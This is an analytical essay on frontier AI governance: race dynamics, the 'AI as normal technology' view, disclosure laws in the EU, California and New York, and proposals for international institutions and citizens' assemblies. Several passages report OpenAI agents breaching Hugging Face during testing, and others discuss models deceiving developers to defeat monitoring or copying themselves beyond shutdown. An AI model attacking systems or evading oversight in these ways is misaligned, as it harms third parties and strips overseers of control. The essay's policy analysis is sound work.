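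Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for the lead also leaves less time for alignment, draws money and staff away from it, encourages secrecy and makes it difficult for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to study the same problem in *The Manhattan Trap*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they concluded that a race to superintelligence would undermine liberal democracy and raise the risks of war and loss of control.

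Supporters of an American lead can reply that a rival might build an uncontrolled superintelligence anyway, and that a careful American company is the better bet. RAND researchers have modelled the choice as a trade-off between the benefits of being first and the dangers of speeding up. If racing raises the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of a rival winning by 30, it makes sense only if a rival's victory would be at least a third as bad as losing control. If the rival speeds up in response, and racing lowers its chance of winning by only 5 points, its victory would have to be at least twice as bad. Few people could accept that it would be, since losing control could mean human extinction.

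The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether China is already going as fast as it can. Rendall and colleagues see no sign of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and say China does not publicly talk or act as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the idea of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States, many of them in the technology industry. This evidence cannot rule out a secret Chinese programme, which would not show up in public statements, but it does suggest that an American sprint could start a race with China.

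## Regulation and resilience without a slowdown

A sprint for superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence is close and would determine who holds power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt both. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did and to spread about as slowly, so they see no need for a race, a ban or a slowdown. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York take catastrophic risks more seriously, but their laws also let development continue, mainly requiring companies to assess the dangers and disclose what they find.

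### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of its use through society, often after firms, habits and laws have changed. They argue that invention can be very fast, but that AI transforms the economy only after the slower stages are complete.

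In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely affected productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line. Safety concerns slow adoption further. For example, the health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the disease.

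High user numbers also don't necessarily mean heavy use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that its use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Their view of loss of control follows from the same picture. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but think people can stop it from gaining much power. They expect a company to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones, and to shut down and redesign a system that misbehaves. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help settle the question. They worry more about inequality, surveillance and concentrated power, which come from people using AI that works. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so the essay does not address the fears behind MAIM.

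### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, including chip export controls, licences and bans on open weights. They think such limits will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, which would push governments towards ever harsher enforcement. They also think the limits make society fragile, because if everyone depends on a few closely guarded models, one stolen copy or shared flaw can defeat the whole defence.

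They would put the main defences where attacks arrive. A model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. They would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment to defend against biological weapons.

Resilience means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Measures such as protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government and building early-warning systems would help whatever AI becomes. Others, including open-weight releases, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

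They have since refined the argument. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledged that harms such as "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. More importantly, their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that attackers don't have to wait for diffusion. A hospital might take ten years to adopt AI, but a criminal could use it against that hospital on the day it is released. Slow economic change therefore does not protect against misuse, and the case for resilience depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

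The same essay describes three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary": it acts on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, which governments should use to strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids. They admit the US government has done little of this. Resilience requires many agencies, legislators and businesses to work together, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies.

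### Fast capabilities and slow diffusion

Some of the 2025 essay's premises look weaker after 2026. It described AI's effect on real-world software engineering as apparently modest, but by June 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. It also predicted that AI research would be automated gradually. That is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, although people still set the research priorities.

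The Hugging Face break-in more directly challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of development matters much less. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during internal testing. Staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, but these did not lead to the immediate shutdown and redesign that Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But the damage was limited, and the NCSC found that ordinary good practice would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, which is good evidence for resilience.

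The evidence on diffusion supports them more. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools, ranging from autocomplete to agents that work alone, with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The gains shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a finished product.

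| Measure of output | Level after adopting all the tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, the output of a single stage is:

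output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the AI's output raises the total by 21%. Even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more or AI took over their part of the work.

Consumers may be another bottleneck. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

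These results support the claim that AI will change the economy more slowly than its abilities suggest. They are much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, because the study does not cover software that companies write for their own use. Anthropic can use a new model to help build the next one without first winning over any customers. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* makes the related point that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

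### Three laws based on disclosure

A government can require disclosure without deciding who is right about superintelligence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says California chose transparency over restrictions on capability to gather the information that later policy will need. The state's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

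New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Before the act was final, lawmakers brought it closer to California's law by replacing much of the text and adopting California's definition of a covered model. The EU's rules are older and apply to more models.

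| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 for general-purpose models | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the European Commission designates | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million in annual revenue | As in California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, keep technical records | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, send risk assessments to the state | Publish and follow a safety framework, file disclosures with the state |
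| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | The Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None | None in the Act itself |

By Epoch AI's estimates, a new model trained with as much compute as Grok-3 would exceed both thresholds, while one trained with as much as GPT-4 would exceed only the EU's. A model trained with as much as DeepSeek-R1 would fall below both, however dangerous it was.

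California's law concerns "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The law covers both misuse and models that evade their developer's control. Each large developer decides which capabilities would pose such a risk and how to test for them. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the code's requirement for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, which means a company has to describe the next level of danger before its model gets there.

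The duty to report incidents can be narrow. Under SB 53 as passed, a loss of control must be reported if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer must also be reported if it defeats monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and the outside investigators found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the incident to California.

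LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies a similar gap in Europe, where the Act's definition of a serious incident may exclude those that cause no physical damage. The Commission tries to close the gap in its guidelines by including serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission's interpretation matters because it alone enforces these rules.

### Whether anyone can stop a model

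SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish or face civil penalties. The law gives California no general power to block a release or halt a training run, but it can make a company's own promise to stop legally binding. In December 2025, METR found that eight of twelve published company policies set conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, the month after the law took effect.

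New York may find it easier to tighten its rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules. The department can fill in details without waiting for the legislature, but it cannot go beyond the powers the Act gives it.

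The European Commission has the strongest formal power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer that refuses. These measures suit models on sale better than models that a company uses only internally, which is where AI research is speeding up.

The United States stopped two frontier models in June 2026 without using any AI safety law. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Anthropic concluded it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's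 *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

The order to Anthropic has all the features of an extraordinary intervention, since it was precautionary, restricted a toolmaker and relied on executive authority. It also shows that a government can act within days. Rasser objects that Washington has no trusted process for judging a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies. Without milder options, officials may do nothing about a moderate danger or shut down a useful product because of it.

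### What supporters want to add

Supporters of disclosure increasingly describe it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law's approach of letting companies design their safety measures while government checks their claims. It also urges California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

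The sponsors of the leading disclosure laws, in California, New York and Illinois, went further in September. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. They expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond, and they want independent third parties to be able to verify any pacing agreement between companies. They evidently do not think their own laws are enough.

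In the same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and other groups in a letter to the Senate. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) also proposes that developers report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated AI research and how well people still supervise it, and that they report material changes within four business days. The four-day deadline is important because a company that had doubled its speed would otherwise make what used to be six months' worth of progress between reports.

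In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the legal journal Just Security in November, Martin and Kelly (2026) propose constraints on both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. They argue that outsiders can verify these constraints, companies can report on them and independent auditors can check them. Companies would then face limits on what they do as well as a duty to describe it. As with embedded evaluators, the value of the checks would depend on how much access the auditors had and whether anyone had to act on their findings.

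Congress could strengthen the state laws or displace them. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. An earlier bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three years from December 2026 would run past the date by which Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than not, so if the federal rules proved too weak, states could not fill the gap before then.

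Until Congress acts, a few states may set the national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common rules everywhere, since California, New York and Illinois are too important to ignore.

### Rules that governments can revise

The case for revisable rules starts from deep disagreement among experts. Singer and colleagues argue that SB 53 eases the evidence dilemma because it produces information for later decisions without locking in a detailed solution. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI call their version "radical optionality", meaning policy that preserves flexibility while AI's future is uncertain. Reporting duties and trained inspectors impose little burden if AI proves to be a normal technology, and they let a government move faster if it does not.

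This reasoning also counts against some of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Nobody can recall the weights of an open model once they are released, whereas a legislature can repeal a licensing rule. A government that wants to preserve its options therefore has a reason to delay the release of the most capable open models, even if it accepts the rest of the case for resilience.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to set AI policy by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the harm it would do. They point out that no one has a set of similar past events from which to calculate the chance, or a precise model of how AI will develop. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a government that declines to estimate the chance still has to decide whether to allow the next training run. Allowing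 the run imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, some of whom have reasonable grounds for fear.

The most serious objection to disclosure is that a report may arrive too late. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face. If another company took as long to discover an incident and then used all the time the law normally allows, California officials could receive the report 22 days after the event and New York officials after ten. That may be soon enough to learn from a break-in, but not to contain a pathogen or an AI system that has copied itself where no one can shut it down. *Radical Optionality* adds that people find exponential progress hard to accept, so officials may underestimate a warning even when it reaches them in time.

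Supporters can reply that disclosure also covers risk assessments and near misses, which may reveal a danger before any disaster. Much of resilience also involves preventing attacks, as when a laboratory supplier refuses a suspicious order. These answers are persuasive for misuse, where known defences work against many attackers. They are weaker for loss of control, because a sufficiently capable system might get past defences that had worked against every earlier system.

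A standing power to halt a training run or internal use would partly meet the objection. Congress could define in advance what evidence would justify a halt, how long it could last and how a company could appeal. This would be less arbitrary than the June order, and it would impose little burden until it was used. Narayanan and Kapoor would worry that officials would use it increasingly widely as AI improved. The power would also work only if someone noticed the danger in time.

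## The tasks given to international institutions

A government can halt training runs only within its own borders, so people who fear what developers abroad might do want international institutions to share the work of governing AI. They often describe these institutions by analogy, as "an IAEA for AI" or "a CERN for AI". Such names can mislead, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects their nuclear material. One supporter of "an IAEA for AI" may want shared benefits while another wants inspectors. The proposals are easier to compare by the tasks they would assign.

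### Seven tasks

Two reviews divide the work of international institutions in similar ways. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models.

| Task | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific agreement | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building |
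| Setting standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Political consensus and norms; coordination of policy |
| Inspecting | Possibly the same organization | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
| Enforcing limits | Possibly the same organization, by controlling inputs such as chips | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
| Responding to emergencies | No model | Stabilization and emergency response |
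| Sharing benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits or access |
| Joint development | Frontier AI Collaborative; AI Safety Project for safety research | International joint research |

Both reviews include a scientific panel, a body for common standards, a way to share access and some joint research. They differ most over emergencies, which only Maas and Villalobos assign to a separate kind of institution. After the Hugging Face break-in, the lack of such an institution in the other review's shorter list looks like a serious gap.

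Building scientific agreement requires the least from governments. The usual precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research without telling governments what to do. Critics cited by Maas and Villalobos doubt that AI is ready for such a panel. The climate panel followed almost two decades of international assessments, and companies control much of the data that an AI panel would need. The UN still created an AI panel, and by late September 2026 it had published a brief on the July break-in. The panel can evidently work quickly once an incident is public. Getting data that companies want to keep private will be harder, as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic suggests.

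Standards go out of date. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If an organisation took four years to revise a limit, developers could by then reach the same performance for about a hundredth of the cost.

Sharing the benefits of AI can be risky, because a model that helps a poorer country discover medicines might also help someone make a weapon. Many countries also lack the infrastructure and training to use such a model. A joint safety project might struggle to get access to the best models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build them.

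### What carries over from the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and CERN

The best argument for copying the IAEA is that advanced chips may be easier to track than nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of the items nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. An AI agency could also copy the IAEA's double role of inspecting countries and helping them use the technology, since a country may accept inspectors more readily from an agency that helps it.

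Uranium is easier to monitor than AI chips. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while weapons typically need about 90%, so an inspector can measure whether a country is moving towards a bomb. The same AI chips can serve a hospital or train a dangerous model. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability also shrinks tenfold every two years.

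The IAEA also cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. This arrangement can work against a small state, but a frontier AI agency would most need to restrain those two countries.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could offer chips on similar terms. But the NPT let the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals. It obliges them to negotiate disarmament but sets no deadline. An AI treaty that restrains only latecomers might reduce misuse, but it would do little about loss of control, which is most likely to start in the leading countries.

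CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that governments can share the cost of equipment that few could afford alone. Cost sharing matters more as training gets more expensive. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. However, CERN's discoveries have little immediate military or commercial value, so its members can publish them freely. A joint AI laboratory would have to decide who could use its models. It would reduce the danger of a race only if its members stopped building rival systems at home.

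### Belfield's four linked institutions

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, combines most of these ideas in a single design with four parts:

1. **National regulators** oversee the largest training runs. Companies at first only notify the government of a planned run. Later they submit a risk assessment, and eventually they may need approval before training starts, as they would for a rocket launch.
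2. **An International AI Agency** brings the national rules into line and checks that countries apply them. It also promotes research and shares benefits.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement** allows advanced chips to go only to countries whose regulation the agency has certified.
4. **A joint project** led by the United States and its allies carries out frontier training with private companies. It begins with a pilot and gradually absorbs the remaining projects.

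The design enforces its rules by controlling access to chips. A company that broke the rules could not buy enough chips for a frontier training run, and a country without certified rules could not import them. The agency would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. The institutes would first run evaluations together, then agree on safeguards at international summits, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres.

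Each step of this gradual approach is useful even if the next one fails. But Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, so on Kokotajlo's forecast an intelligence explosion would probably come first.

The incentive works best on countries that have to import chips. It gives the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, little reason to accept inspection. It could attract China if certification gave it access to chips it cannot otherwise buy, but that would require the United States to relax its export controls in return.

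The joint project is the most contentious part. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than projects run by large technology companies or a single country. But agreements with adversaries come last in the sequence, so China's rivals would pool their resources for years before reaching any agreement with China. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a single American project because they think it would provoke China in much the same way.

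Belfield assumes that more computing power will remain the main source of progress, and accepts that the argument weakens if algorithms improve sharply or developers learn to train models across scattered sites. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains come increasingly from refinement after initial training, which already gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

### A treaty that allows development on conditions

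*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which developers could train a model above a set compute threshold only under close supervision. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would not need a joint project or a new central agency.

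The treaty is conditional because a pause depends on what the auditors find. MIRI's agreement would forbid every new model above its limit, while a developer under this treaty could continue as long as it passed its audits. As with a capability trigger, nobody has to set a date for a pause in advance.

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds for training compute that differ by a factor of 10,000. Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. GPT-4 would exceed all four. Some proposals add higher tiers. Bilge would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for an international laboratory and prohibit anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵, slightly more than GPT-4 used.

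The three audits cover different failures. A model can pass every safety test and still be dangerous if thieves can copy its weights, and good security is little help if managers ignore warnings from their own staff. The audit of the model itself is the least reliable, because small changes to a test's wording can alter the result considerably and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

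The treaty's effect depends on whether a model must be shown to be dangerous before it is restricted, or shown to be safe before it is allowed. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. He wants tests that would persuade a sceptical government, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that a model is safe.

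If auditors have to prove danger, most models whose safety is in doubt will go ahead. If developers have to prove safety, they may all fail because no existing test can provide the proof, which would turn the conditional treaty into a ban in practice. Governments could choose a standard in between, but they would have to write it down before signing.

Under the treaty, governments would also have to accept that foreign officials could stop their companies' projects. The US government, for example, might have to halt an American project because auditors in other countries objected to the results. Existing institutes mostly test models with the developers' cooperation. Using them would save time, but it would not make it easier for governments to give foreign officials this power.

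### What governments had agreed by December 2026

As of December 2026, no treaty limits the training of frontier AI. The main rules that bind companies across borders are the EU's AI Act, which covers models sold in its 27 member states, and American export controls on chips. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The newer initiatives are advisory, political or still being planned.

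| Initiative | Participants | Main task | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Experts appointed through the UN | Scientific agreement | Advisory |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Political agreement | None |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Standards, and a request to explore a new institution | None |
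| US–China incident channel | Two governments | Emergencies | Political agreement |
| Paris declaration | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups at signing | Shared evaluations | Political promise |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China | Cooperation and governance | Depends on its final terms |
| Manchester Compact | Planned by Britain for the G20 | Oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Not yet negotiated |

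The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. In September, 128 of the 194 speakers in the Assembly's general debate raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. They did not ask for the institution to have the power to enforce limits. The published list of signatories did not include leaders of the United States, China, Britain or France.

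The Security Council then held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The Future of Life Institute reported that Altman, Amodei and Delangue called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The South Korean news site inews24 reported that Trump told the General Assembly the existing justice system could deal with problems caused by AI.

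At the same session, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral system of risk management with independent oversight. French President Emmanuel Macron's priority was for countries to pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, so that they would not depend on the United States or China. The project would add another frontier developer and bring the usual trade-offs of an open-weight release.

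Three days after Trump's speech, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI by November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement gave few details. Hürriyet Daily News reported that officials had also discussed early warnings of potential threats.

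The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's new term for AI, while China's State Council referred to "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments will need a common definition of what to report.

A hotline is most useful for preventing conflict between states. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital by accident, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not an act of war. But officials can only pass on what they know, and a company may be slow to notice what its agents have done. A hotline also does not prevent the accident itself.

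In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose an international institution for AI, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) calls for a UN-centred system that gives all countries an equal chance to develop AI. Its contributors, many of them from Chinese companies and institutes, criticise export controls as divisive.

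A UN-centred system would suit China, which could expect support there from countries that want access to AI and dislike American controls. American plans for a club of allies also suit the United States, so self-interest is no reason to dismiss the proposal. It is better judged by whether China would let foreign inspectors into its own data centres.

On November 9, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, also commits them to releasing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that people can compare them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed at once, but Google, Meta and xAI, the other three of the five developers Epoch AI lists as best resourced, did not. Like the companies in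 the White House Accord, the signatories made a political promise that no court can enforce.

Britain hopes to bring in more of the large powers. On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 usually works by consensus, so the United States could insist on weak terms or block the compact.

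### Two powers, a club or every state

The case for starting with the United States and China is that they have most of the leading developers, and that a small negotiation can move faster. If each country independently had a 99% chance of accepting a given text, two countries would both accept it 98% of the time, 20 countries would all accept it 82% of the time, and all 193 members of the UN would accept it only about 14% of the time. Majority voting would remove the need for unanimity, but a majority could not make the United States or China comply.

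Speed matters most to people who expect superintelligence within a few years and fear loss of control, so Kokotajlo's group and MIRI both start with an agreement between the United States and China. But the two governments might agree only on what suits them, such as keeping advanced AI from everyone else. Other countries would share the danger with no say in how much risk to accept, and some might host companies that wanted to avoid the rules.

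A club of democracies could agree on demanding standards without waiting for China, as both Amodei's plan and Belfield's joint project propose. Clubs can also spread their rules to non-members. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the precedents that Ho and colleagues cite, began as a small group fighting money laundering. Countries outside the group now follow its standards because being on its blacklist is costly. A club that controlled chips or large markets could put similar pressure on AI developers.

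The coalition that formed in 2026 includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so shared democratic values do not define it. It also does not include the government with the most power over frontier companies. Its members can still exclude unsafe products from their markets, as the Future of Life Institute wants, but this would not affect models that companies use only internally.

The case for including every state is partly practical, because a criminal can run an open-weight model almost anywhere and a secret project needs only one willing host. Countries where few people use AI may also refuse limits unless they get a share of the benefits. Above all, supporters think people who could die in a disaster should have some say in how to prevent it. Talks among all states are slow, though, and a text that 193 governments can accept may require very little.

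Governments can assign different tasks to groups with different members. The United States and China can run a hotline, a club of countries can develop tests, and the UN can assess evidence and discuss access. The Center on International Cooperation describes efforts at all three scales as already under way. Enforcing limits on frontier AI is the hardest task to assign, because it requires the United States and China to accept the limits and enough other countries to help prevent evasion.

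### A citizens' assembly

All of these arrangements leave decisions to governments and companies. The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the public should decide what AI is for and what it must never do. Landemore's plan has three tiers, so that it produces something useful even if time is short:

1. Companies use their chatbots to consult people around the world and produce a draft statement of principles within months.
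2. Participants debate the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and revise it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

The UN would convene the final assembly. The assembly's text would have moral force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and governments that ignored it would damage their reputations.

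The technology for the first tier exists. In a single week, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries about AI. Meta has run small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality, with almost 6,500 people in 32 countries taking part. These examples show that companies can consult widely, but they don't show that governments will act on the answers.

The fast tier also has the weakest claim to represent humanity. It reaches only people who use the chatbots, and companies would be running a consultation on how they themselves should be restricted. Landemore acknowledges these limits and cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that AI models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in 88 countries. A model that summarised millions of responses might skew them towards those values. The later tiers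 would correct some of these problems, if there were time for them.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Audrey Tang, September 2026) gives a second reason for an assembly. It compares the AI race to a stag hunt, where everyone does best by cooperating but will cooperate only if they trust the others to do so. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang want to raise that confidence through verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators brought in by the companies cannot be that witness for a rival government, so Landemore and Tang propose an assembly independent of both companies and states.

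Whether this would work depends on what leaders want. If beating a rival that has slowed down has a payoff of 12, which is higher than the payoff from a shared slowdown, then racing is the better choice even for a country that fully trusts its rival. Trump's speech to the UN suggests that he sees the race this way. Trust alone would not change his view or his voters' views, but an assembly might.

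Assemblies are also a poor fit for some tasks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they usually lack the specialised knowledge to diagnose a technical failure, and that sharing the necessary details could be dangerous. Emergencies may require a response before members could meet. Assemblies are better suited to questions of value. For example, the conditional treaty leaves open how much risk is acceptable and whether developers or auditors should bear the burden of proof. An assembly could settle both questions in advance, and the auditors could then apply its decisions.

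## What an agreement can measure and verify

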